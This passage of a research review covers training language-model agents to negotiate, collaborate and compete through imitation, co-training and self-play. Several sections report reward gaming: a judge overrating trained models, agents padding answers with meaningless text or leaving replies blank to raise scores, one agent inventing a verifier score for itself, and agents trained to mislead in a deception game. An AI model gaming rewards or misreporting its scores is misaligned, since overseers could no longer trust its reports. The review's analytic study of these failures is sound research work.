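The judge scored the trained model almost as high as GPT-4, while the human raters scored it about a point below GPT-4. The judge gave every model higher scores than the human raters did, but the gap grew from 0.36 for untrained Mistral to 1.42 for the fully trained model. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.86 for GPT-4's conversations and 0.58 for the trained model's. Training had selected conversations that the judge scored highly, and some of what raised those scores evidently did not help achieve the goal.

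A sample of 28 is too small to support many firm conclusions. The one-point gap between the trained model and GPT-4 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.213), and the trained model's improvement in goal completion over untrained Mistral narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Its improvements in believability, relationships and respect for social rules were statistically significant. This is good evidence that imitation improved the model's social behavior, but weaker evidence that it made the model better at achieving its goals.

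The partner's scores support the same conclusion. Every model in this comparison talked to GPT-3.5, which the human raters also scored. GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 for its own goals against GPT-4 and 5.55 against the trained model, higher than the trained model's own 4.29. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sides were reaching agreements that satisfied both. The scores are also consistent with the trained model having learned to be agreeable and give away more than it needs to.

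### When only one side knows the method

If a model copies the expert's weaknesses through imitation, training it on better examples might remove them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SOTOPIA-Ω* that when GPT-4 plays both characters, its goal scores hardly improve after the first few turns because each character keeps repeating its position. They argue that models trained on such conversations learn to deadlock too.

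They therefore had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, follow a procedure from negotiation theory whenever a conversation was going badly. Each side states what it values and by how much, estimates what the other side values, and looks for things that matter a lot to itself and little to the other. Both then make proposals and revise them until they agree. In milder conflicts, the model got only a reminder to consider the other side's perspective, or no help. After SFT on the resulting conversations, Mistral-7B scored 8.07 for goal completion with GPT-3.5 as its partner, compared with 7.62 for GPT-4. On the hard tasks, it scored 6.31 against GPT-4's 5.92.

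This is probably the strongest result for the view that good examples are enough, since a small model overtook GPT-4 without any RL. The scores came from GPT-4 as judge, however, and SOTOPIA-π had already shown that such a judge can overrate models trained this way. Zhang and colleagues also varied the examples and the partner, which says more about what the model had learned. These are the goal scores on hard tasks:

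| Training examples | GPT-3.5 as partner | Copy of itself as partner |
|---|---|---|
| No added strategy | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Strategy chosen to fit the conflict | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| Both sides always follow the procedure | 5.96 | 7.24 |
| Only one side follows the procedure | 5.94 | 6.89 |

Adding strategy where it was needed raised the score by 1.09 when the partner was a copy with the same training, but by only 0.30 when the partner was GPT-3.5. Examples in which both sides always followed the procedure helped a lot between copies but not at all with GPT-3.5. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3.5 is a poor negotiator, since Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had found that strong models do worse with weak partners. But we would also expect this pattern if the model had learned its half of a routine that works best when the other side knows it too.

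Examples in which only one side followed the procedure didn't help with GPT-3.5 either, even though they show how to negotiate with somebody who doesn't cooperate in the search for a deal. Training on them before or after the two-sided examples was much worse, with scores of about 3.4 to 3.5, below untrained Mistral's 3.84. Zhang and colleagues think the two kinds of conversation taught conflicting habits.

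With any kind of imitation, a new partner can lead the conversation into situations that the examples don't cover. If each of a partner's ten replies has a 5% chance of being unlike anything in the examples, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be. Pre-training may still help the model recover. Neither SOTOPIA-π nor SOTOPIA-Ω tested its trained models against partners chosen for unexpected behavior, such as a seller who lies about the deadline, stops answering, or withdraws an offer after the buyer has accepted it. Evidence from other settings is therefore needed, such as a failed test of imitation in the MAPoRL experiments on training teammates together, and comparisons of imitation with RL in games where players hide their roles.

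## The view that teammates must be trained together

No set of examples covers everything a partner might do, so another approach is to let agents practise with one another. In co-training, each agent encounters its teammates' actual mistakes and habits, and its reward depends on the outcome of the whole exchange. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, argue that language models need this kind of practice to collaborate well, and they support the claim with a small mathematical game and experiments on models that answer questions as a team. Their method applies multi-agent RL after pre-training, so it is still fine-tuning in the broad sense.

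### Why a lone learner may refuse to collaborate

The game has two agents and two turns. In each turn, an agent can work independently, using a conventional approach with a fair chance of being right, or collaborate by contributing a partial idea. A partial idea is less likely to be right by itself, so collaborating earns less at first. But if both agents collaborate in the first turn, they can combine their ideas and earn a high reward in the second.

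Suppose working independently earns 0.5 a turn, collaborating earns 0.3, and a successful combination earns 1. Collaborating in the last turn can't pay off later, so only the first choice matters. These are one agent's total rewards over both turns:

| | Partner collaborates first | Partner works independently |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent collaborates first** | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| **Agent works independently** | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

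If only one agent is learning, its partner collaborates with some fixed probability π. Collaborating then gives the learner an average reward of 1.3π + 0.8(1 − π), against 1.0 for working independently, so collaborating is better when π is above 0.4. If the partner collaborates less often than that, training teaches the agent to work alone, which is the best response.

If both agents are learning, the game has two equilibria, because each agent does best by matching the other. Park and colleagues give each agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, a common device in RL, and work out which equilibrium the pair approaches as the bonus shrinks to zero. By an earlier result in game theory, it is the less risky one, meaning the choice that does better against a partner equally likely to do either thing. Against such a partner, collaborating earns (1.3 + 0.8)/2 = 1.05 and working independently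 earns 1.0, so the two learners collaborate. The general condition is

$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$$

where the three rewards are for combining ideas, working independently and collaborating. The right-hand side is 0.9 here. (The main text of MAPoRL swaps two terms of this condition, which would make the threshold 0.7, but the proof in the appendix gives 0.9. A reward of 1 exceeds both.)

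The same condition weakens the argument for co-training. In this game, two learners collaborate in exactly the cases where a single learner would collaborate with a fixed partner that collaborates at random half the time. Training with that fixed partner therefore works as well as training with one that learns.

Park and colleagues also analysed games of 10 and 20 turns. The high reward began only after both agents had collaborated in a set number of turns, ranging from about half of them to all but one. A learner paired with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more often, starting from the first turn. But the fixed partner chose at random, regardless of what the learner did. If a ten-turn game required nine joint collaborations before the high reward, a learner that always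 collaborated would reach it with this partner only about 4% of the time, so giving up was sensible. A frozen language model does respond to what it reads, so it might be a much better partner than this one.

### Rewards that look ahead

In the experiments, several copies of a small model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and try again. The team's answer is the majority answer after the last turn. A verifier model, trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer at every turn. It classified answers correctly 91% of the time in mathematics and 92% in language inference.

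If an agent earned only the score of its current answer, it would get nothing for a wrong answer that gave its teammates a useful idea. The influence-aware reward therefore also counts the answers that come later. For agent *a* at turn *t* of *T*, it is

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{V_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar{V}_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}$$

Here *V*<sub>*t,a*</sub> is the verifier's score for the agent's own answer, the barred *V* is the average score of all the agents' answers at a later turn, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns.

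In a hypothetical example with two agents, two turns and γ = 1, agent A's first answer is wrong and scores 0.2, but it contains the right equation. In the second turn, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7, an average of 0.8, so the reward for A's first answer is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. If A had instead given a plausible answer that scored 0.6 but misled both agents, so that each scored 0.3 in the second turn, the reward would be (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Training would therefore favour the answer with the right equation. With γ = 0.5, the rewards would be 0.40 and 0.50, and training would favour the plausible answer.

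It isn't clear how much this reward contributed to the results. In their experimental settings, Park and colleagues list γ = 1 for a simpler version that counts only the agent's own later answers. Under that version, an agent is rewarded for helping a teammate only if the teammate's better answer then helps the agent itself, which takes at least three turns.

Each agent has its own adapter for each turn and learns from its own rewards using PPO. No agent's update accounts for what its teammates are learning, so this is naive multi-agent RL. This causes fewer problems here than it might in other settings, because all the agents are rewarded for correct answers.

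Park and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one and penalizing it equally for the reverse. Developers can set different amounts depending on whether most of the other agents were right or wrong, to encourage an agent to accept good arguments or to resist bad ones.

The bonuses for persuasion depend on the group's majority instead. Suppose one agent says a coat cost $50, which is right, and two say $48. If the majority answers $50 in the next turn, the first agent earns a bonus for persuading the others. An agent whose own answer was wrong can also earn a bonus when the majority becomes right, since its answer may have contained a useful step.

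Rewarding agents for accepting a correct majority had the clearest effect, raising the surplus of good revisions over bad ones by 9.5%. Park and colleagues also report a 17.2% improvement from rewarding useful wrong answers, but their tables mix up some of the measures, so this figure is less reliable. They describe the gain in accuracy from the bonuses as modest.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without reasoning better. They wrote very short answers, so Park and colleagues added a penalty for answers under 50 tokens. In the language task, the agents then padded their answers with meaningless text, so the researchers added a check for whether an answer contained any reasoning.

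### What the trained teams could do

Most of the experiments used a version of Phi-3 with 3.4 billion weights. Park and colleagues trained two agents over three turns and tested teams of three. They trained only the second and third turns, so the first answers still came from the original model. The questions came from GSM8K and ANLI. GSM8K is a set of school math problems. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, using examples chosen to fool language models.

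Untrained teams did not improve with discussion, even when they could write answers twice as long. Trained teams improved on both sets. Park and colleagues then tested each trained team on the subject it had not trained on, and these were the accuracies after each turn:

| Training and test | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on language, tested on mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
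| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on language | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

In mathematics, the trained team gained 4.3 points during the discussion while the untrained team lost 3.7, leaving the trained team 8.0 points ahead. Much of what the agents learned was therefore to avoid talking one another out of right answers.

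In another check, the models answered questions with no discussion to read. Untrained Phi-3 got 60.9% of the mathematics questions right, and the models trained for the second and third turns got 60.4% and 61.1%. In language inference the figures were 45.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. Training had improved the models' use of other agents' answers but not their ability to answer questions alone.

The agents had help in using them, though. From the second turn on, the prompt included the verifier's score for each agent's previous answer and a note that a high score meant the answer was probably right. An agent could improve just by copying the highest-scoring answer, without judging the arguments, and that habit would carry over from language to mathematics.

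In at least one case, copying would have failed. A puzzle described a serum that makes a person grow an extra arm every three days and an extra leg every five, and asked how many new limbs would appear in fifteen days. All three agents' first answers were wrong and scored below 0.17, but two of the agents had correctly worked out five arms and three legs before making a mistake. In the next turn, all three trained agents added the two numbers and answered 8. The untrained agents, given the same first answers, made new errors. One of them made up a verifier score of 0.932 for its own answer, which the verifier scored at 0.13. Park and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it shows that trained agents can combine partial work but not how often they do. A test with the scores hidden would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

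Park and colleagues also trained pairs of different models, Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 with Llama-3-8B, and found that models with different strengths could do better together. All these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may need less training to discuss an answer sensibly. The game experiment compared a lone learner with a pair, but the experiments with language models never trained one agent alongside frozen partners, so they don't show whether the teammates had to learn too.

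### A failed attempt at imitation

Park and colleagues compared co-training with imitation. They had untrained models hold 12,800 discussions of mathematics problems, matching the number of problems they had used for RL. They discarded badly formatted discussions and those that ended in a wrong majority answer, then kept the 1,280 whose final answers the verifier scored highest. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce these discussions.

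The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original, by 11.1 points in the second turn (57.8%) and 11.4 points in the third (52.5%). Park and colleagues were surprised and repeated the test with different amounts of randomness in the models' answers, but the fine-tuned model did worse every time.

One explanation is that the examples showed little collaboration. A discussion would pass every filter if every agent were right from the start and then restated its answer twice. The model would learn how a successful discussion ends without seeing how agents correct a mistake. Subramaniam and colleagues deliberately included corrected errors in their critics' examples, and their Phi-3 teams improved.

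The two kinds of training also differed in their data. RL scored the model's new attempts on 12,800 problems, including the failures, while SFT used a fixed set a tenth that size. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might work with much more data, and note that other researchers had got repeated rounds of SFT to work by adding better examples. The result is good evidence against copying a weak model's successful discussions, but much weaker evidence against imitating a skilled team or using the kind of supervised corrections that MapCoder-Lite used.

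### Practice partners and permanent teammates

An earlier method used a teammate only as a training aid. *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CORY, which makes two copies of a model. One copy, the pioneer, answers a question. The other, the observer, reads the question and the pioneer's answer before giving its own. Each copy receives the sum of both rewards, so if the pioneer's answer earns 0 and the observer's earns 1, both receive 1.

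An observer that always sees its partner's answer may come to rely on it, so CORY swaps the roles at intervals, and after training either copy can work alone. Ma and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Llama-2, both now very old, training them to write positive film reviews and solve school mathematics problems. For a given reward, the models stayed closer to their original behaviour than models trained alone with PPO. These results show that learning beside a partner can improve a single model, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the model deals better with other agents.

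Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, return to models that will keep working as a team. They treat collaboration as a fully cooperative game, partly because individual rewards would require developers to design a complicated reward for every role. Their algorithm, MAGRPO, extends GRPO's comparisons within a group to several agents working over several turns. They used it to train teams for writing and coding, which is closer to ordinary work than a discussion that ends in a vote because the agents must produce a single piece of text or code together.

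### When one agent stops contributing

A shared reward is simple, but it doesn't distinguish between the agent that solved the problem and one that did nothing. Suppose a planner writes a complete solution and a second agent replies "I agree." If the team is right in one attempt out of four, GRPO gives every token in the correct attempt an advantage of 1.73, including the tokens of "I agree." If the second agent catches a real error in another attempt, but the plan fails for a different reason, the update makes that behaviour less likely. The problem of working out which agent deserves the reward is called credit assignment.

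*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports agents idling in this way in ReMA, a system for mathematics. In ReMA, a meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents take turns, and only the final answer earns a reward. After training, the reasoning agent often left its reply blank, or summarised and copied what the other agent had written.

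To measure this, Zhang and colleagues made the model ignore one step of the conversation by blocking its attention to the tokens in that step. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next step with and without the blocked text, using a measure called KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the next token is either "8" or "6", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 when the agent's step is visible. If blocking the step changes both probabilities to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, so the step mattered. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is zero, and the step had no effect on the prediction.

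Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then dropped almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent came to dominate. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% and partly restored the reasoning agent's influence.

The shared reward was only part of the cause. ReMA's training formula divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation, so if a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both succeed, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so the updates favoured them. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula also penalises short failures less, but by the same arithmetic it penalises them more,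 so their explanation works only for successes. The two agents also share one set of weights, with different prompts, and neither could gain at the other's expense. The apparent exploitation of one agent by the other was partly a side effect of how the algorithm averaged its updates.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds an individual reward for influence. During training, it deletes a step from the history and measures how much the probability of the next step changes. A single measurement may depend on the step's wording, so it averages over steps with similar meanings from other attempts. A misleading plan can influence what follows as much as a good one, so Dr. MAMR combines the influence reward with the reward for the final answer.

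More active agents hold longer conversations, in which the reasoning agent may cling to an early mistake. Dr. MAMR lets it discard its previous replies and start again from the other agent's instructions. To score a restart, the program deletes those earlier replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more probable. If it does, the restart earns a reward when the final answer was right and a penalty when it was wrong. These are the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

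| Method | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent, GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA did worse than a single agent trained on the same kind of problems, which is some evidence against the view that teammates should learn together. Dr. MAMR did better than both, but it was trained to decide when to start again, and the single agent had no comparable training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the smaller model without restarts on four of the tests, where it averaged 47.2, compared with 50.0 for the full method and 46.2 for the single agent. Most of the team's lead on these tests therefore came from learning when to discard earlier work, which a model working alone could perhaps learn too.

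### Comparing the team with and without an agent

Influence is an indirect measure, and a more direct one is whether the team does better with the agent than without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. They also have the Solver answer the question without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the score the Solver earned alone:

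| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

Under the shared reward, the Thinker gets 1 point when the team answers correctly, even if the Solver could have answered unaided. The counterfactual reward subtracts the score the Solver would have got alone, so the Thinker gets 0 in that case, and loses a point if its reasoning makes the Solver miss a question it would have got right. This subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because the team can't produce an answer without it, so the Solver's reward combines the team's score with the score it gets when working alone.

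The Solver's separate attempt does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting such a score leaves the average direction of the Thinker's updates unchanged, though it can make them less noisy. Over enough attempts, then, the shared reward would also give an idle reply no net encouragement, because the reply's lucky successes and unlucky failures would cancel out. Counterfactual credit may get there with fewer attempts. (In practice, the researchers also rescale the rewards, so the proof describes an idealised version.)

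The results were mixed. With GRPO, counterfactual credit beat shared rewards on MATH500 for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. On AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems, one model improved from 42.5% to 52.5% and another fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different algorithm, a third model scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for shared rewards. The method also used extra computation for the separate attempts. Li and colleagues note that in some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker. In those cases, removing the Thinker may be the best way to improve performance.

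Removing agents one at a time can also mislead. If two agents independently find the same bug, the team still succeeds without one of them, so neither gets credit. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible smaller team. But ten agents have 1,024 possible subsets, far too many to run for each training question.

### What developers disclose about training teams

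Credit assignment gets harder as teams grow, and some commercial teams are now very large. Zhang (2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and identified Kimi as the clearest public example of a system trained to run a team. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, reported that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, could direct up to 300 over 4,000.

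The best-documented commercial example of training for teamwork involves no co-training. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen, which avoids having to divide credit among a hundred learners. The orchestrator's reward has three parts, and the main one is the quality of the final result. The second rewards it for starting sub-agents that work in parallel, because an orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything itself. That alone would encourage it to start sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the third rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduces the last two parts to zero during training, so the orchestrator is eventually rewarded only for the final result.

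*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a similar reward, with points for a correct answer, a valid format, efficiency, and varied use of tools and agents, including calling several at once. Such bonuses are proxies for useful parallel work, and may be imperfect ones. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, found that Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model tested. But Kimi's speed-up, measured by comparing the time the work would have taken in sequence with the time it actually took, was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents. Sub-agents that wait for one another or repeat one another's work increase the number running at once without making the work faster.

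By contrast, the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how their agents work in parallel, but not whether the companies used RL to train them to coordinate, according to Zhang's survey. This makes it hard to interpret the success of teams that seem to rely only on prompts, since their models may have had undisclosed training in coordination.

The largest such success is a team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026). The team had to prove 60 statements, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem, in a language that lets a computer check each step. The prompt assigned one agent to lead and divide the work among the other 999, who were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange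 notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours. In September, the proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a platform designed for the purpose, but the later team started with 47 results proved in that earlier project.

Organisation clearly mattered. Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and moving to the special platform solved the problem. By November, a more capable model managed with general-purpose tools and two roles. This strongly supports the view that roles can be enough, at least for work that divides into pieces that a computer can check.

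Working in the team took less social skill. A helper had to know which tasks were free and what the lead was trying to achieve, but no other agent had a reason to mislead it or pursue a different result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and replies, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have goals of their own and no clear hierarchy. Co-training has mostly not addressed that difficulty either, since the teammates in MAPoRL, ReMA and Li and colleagues' experiments were all working toward the same right answer.

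## The view that models learn by competing with themselves

Unlike those teammates, an opponent can gain by misleading the other side. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model being trained. The method has long been used in games, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s to AlphaGo.

Self-play is appealing partly because a program can use the rules to determine who won, so nobody has to label answers or write example solutions, and there is no limit on the number of games. The opponent also improves with the learner, which keeps the rewards varied enough to learn from. A beginner that loses every game to an expert gets the same reward whatever it tries, but a beginner playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, and still does after both have improved.

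### Three games and one set of weights

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player text games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, both players see the whole board. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods such as wheat and gold, which they value differently, and neither knows the other's values.

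All three games are zero-sum, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the negotiation, the player whose goods gain more value wins, whereas in the chair sale both sides could come out ahead. A trade worth 6 to one player and 8 to the other is therefore bad for the first player, even though both players' goods gain value.

One model plays both sides. The prompt describes the state of the game and specifies which player the model is. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move, the program updates the game, and the same model takes the other player's turn. When the game ends, training adjusts the model's one set of weights to make the winner's turns more likely and the loser's less likely.

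The two roles are not equally easy, since moving first is an advantage in Tic-Tac-Toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of results, or baseline, for each role *p* in each game *G*, and subtracts it from the result *R*:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. Its baseline settles near 0.2 and the second player's near −0.2. A win then has an advantage of 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, because winning from the weaker position is better evidence of good play. One baseline shared by both roles wouldn't help, because the two results in every game add up to zero.

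Without the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse.

### Better reasoning, and the trouble with fixed opponents

SPIRAL's main test had nothing to do with games. Liu and colleagues gave the trained models eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights and no instruction tuning:

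| Training | Games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | All three | 39.7 |
| Self-play | All three | 44.5 |
| Self-play | Kuhn Poker | 43.4 |
| RL against a fixed Gemini model | Kuhn Poker | 33.4 |
| RL against a fixed Mistral model | Kuhn Poker | 29.6 |

Doubling the number of games to imitate did not change the average. Self-play helped less when a model had already received a lot of post-training. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4.

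Training against fixed opponents didn't improve scores on these tests. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from zero early in training to 37.5% by step 128 and 62.5% by step 384. The self-play model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first learner was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses and had stopped developing. But ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, so the better evidence is that the test scores didn't rise with it. Liu and colleagues also didn't try a frozen opponent of about the learner's own strength, which would show whether the opponent has to keep learning or only has to be evenly matched.

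A similar experiment in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. One model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe against itself and another against a fixed expert program. The expert-trained model became better at Tic-Tac-Toe, scoring 88.0 when moving first, compared with 75.3 for the model that played itself. But it did worse at Connect Four, which neither had practised, scoring 20.4 compared with 30.7. A model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero in all five other games. It may no longer have been able to produce a legal move in them, which is a more basic failure than a narrow strategy.

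### What the games taught about opponents

A higher mathematics score is evidence of better reasoning, but mathematics problems don't test whether a model understands an opponent. Ordinary RL on mathematics problems alone raised the same Qwen model's score to 46.0, slightly above SPIRAL's 44.5. The gain from games could therefore come entirely from practice in working through problems step by step.

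Liu and colleagues' analysis fits that reading. They used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring habits of reasoning in the model's games and in its mathematics solutions. By the end of training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. A player holding the jack in Kuhn Poker, for example, works out that folding loses one chip and calling a bet loses two. Both habits are useful, and neither requires a theory of what the other player wants.

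The theory of zero-sum games explains why self-play might not teach one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent whatsoever. Suppose the first player in Kuhn Poker has the queen and checks, meaning that it declines to bet. The second player should always bet with the king, and bluff with the jack one time in three. Three bets in four then come from a king, so a first player who calls loses 2 chips three times for every time it wins 2, an average loss of 1. Folding also loses 1. The second player has left its opponent with no good reply, and needed to know nothing about that opponent to do it. It could win more by noticing that a particular opponent folds too often, but a copy with the same weights gives it little practice with unusual opponents. (Self-play doesn't always reach an equilibrium, and in a social dilemma the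 equilibrium it reaches may be a bad one.)

SPIRAL's results on other games are more relevant to social competence. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other in conversation. The untrained model won 49.6% of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the model trained on all three training games won 84.0%. But a model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe won 79.9%, compared with 82.8% for one trained only on negotiation, so practice with hidden motives evidently accounted for little of the improvement.

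Some of the improvement was probably just learning to follow the rules. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the untrained model won 0.2% of games and every trained model won more than 97%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model with no self-play training also won 97.6%. That model was better at Simple Negotiation than any of the self-play models, winning 46.2% of games against Gemini, compared with 39.1% for the negotiation specialist.

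### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A win can come from a trick that works in only one game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that SPIRAL's reward can't distinguish "King beats Queen" from a habit such as listing the cases and comparing their expected values. They had GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the reasoning, and changed the advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

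The transferability score φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract, well-structured reasoning. The progress score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent from turn to turn. If a win has an advantage of 0.8, and the reasoning is moderately abstract (φ = 0.5) and develops well (ψ = 1), the advantage is reduced to 0.6. If the model wins by a rule of thumb and both scores are zero, the win has no effect on the weights.

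As a side effect, the multiplication also shrinks the penalty for losing with a rule of thumb, while a loss with abstract reasoning gets the full penalty. So φ favours abstract reasoning only if that reasoning wins more often than average. The second term rewards good development whether the player wins or loses.

Feng and colleagues compared their method with their own run of SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base:

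| Test | Untrained | SPIRAL, their run | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The doubling on AIME amounts to three more problems out of 30. Over the eight tests that Liu and colleagues used, the untrained model averaged 33.1, SPIRAL 37.5 and STRATAGEM 43.3. SPIRAL's gain in this run was therefore less than half the 10.5 points that Liu and colleagues reported, and STRATAGEM fell slightly short of their 44.5. The amount of training may explain this, since Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run and Liu and colleagues about 200.

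The scoring is less well suited to teaching a model about its opponents. The instructions to GPT-4 reward changing a plan in response to the other player's move, but this counts for only a quarter of ψ, and so for at most 0.05 of the advantage. The same instructions give a remark that begins "Opponents usually..." as an example of reasoning that deserves a low φ. That makes sense for mathematics, but a negotiator needs to notice what a particular seller usually does.

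### Hundreds of games instead of three

With only three games, models can also run out of things to learn from self-play. Two good players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, and a draw gives little information about which moves were better. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on SPIRAL's games, and draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31%.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 invent more games. It wrote a description of each game and then the code, inside a fixed template that handled rewards and hidden information. A second model from a different family wrote its own version from the description alone, and a program rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. This process yielded 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three and changes to rules, board sizes and notation, these made 336 variants.

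SPIRAL's running averages don't work well with so many variants, because a training run visits each one only a few times. GameSmith plays each sampled variant five times. The baseline for each play is halfway between the average result of the other four plays and a prediction based on the variant's features. If the other four average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The prediction uses results from all the other variants, so it is available even for a variant the model has never played.

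Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated games that a 32-billion-weight model had played against itself, and then trained by self-play. Its average over 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play, so imitation accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. With SPIRAL's three games and its original baselines, the average was 60.6 after imitation and 62.5 after self-play.

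With the number of recorded games held constant, imitating 23 families of games instead of 4 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. But games weren't essential, since imitating the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems gave 60.8. The written reasoning mattered far more than the moves. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the examples and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8, well below that of the untrained model.

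Li and colleagues also tested how well the models played, using 54 variants that neither had trained on and an opponent neither had met, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These are the percentages of best-of-three series that each model won:

| Games used in training | Stage | Cards | Grid | Negotiation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three | Imitation | 34.1 | 12.8 | 32.7 | 26.7 |
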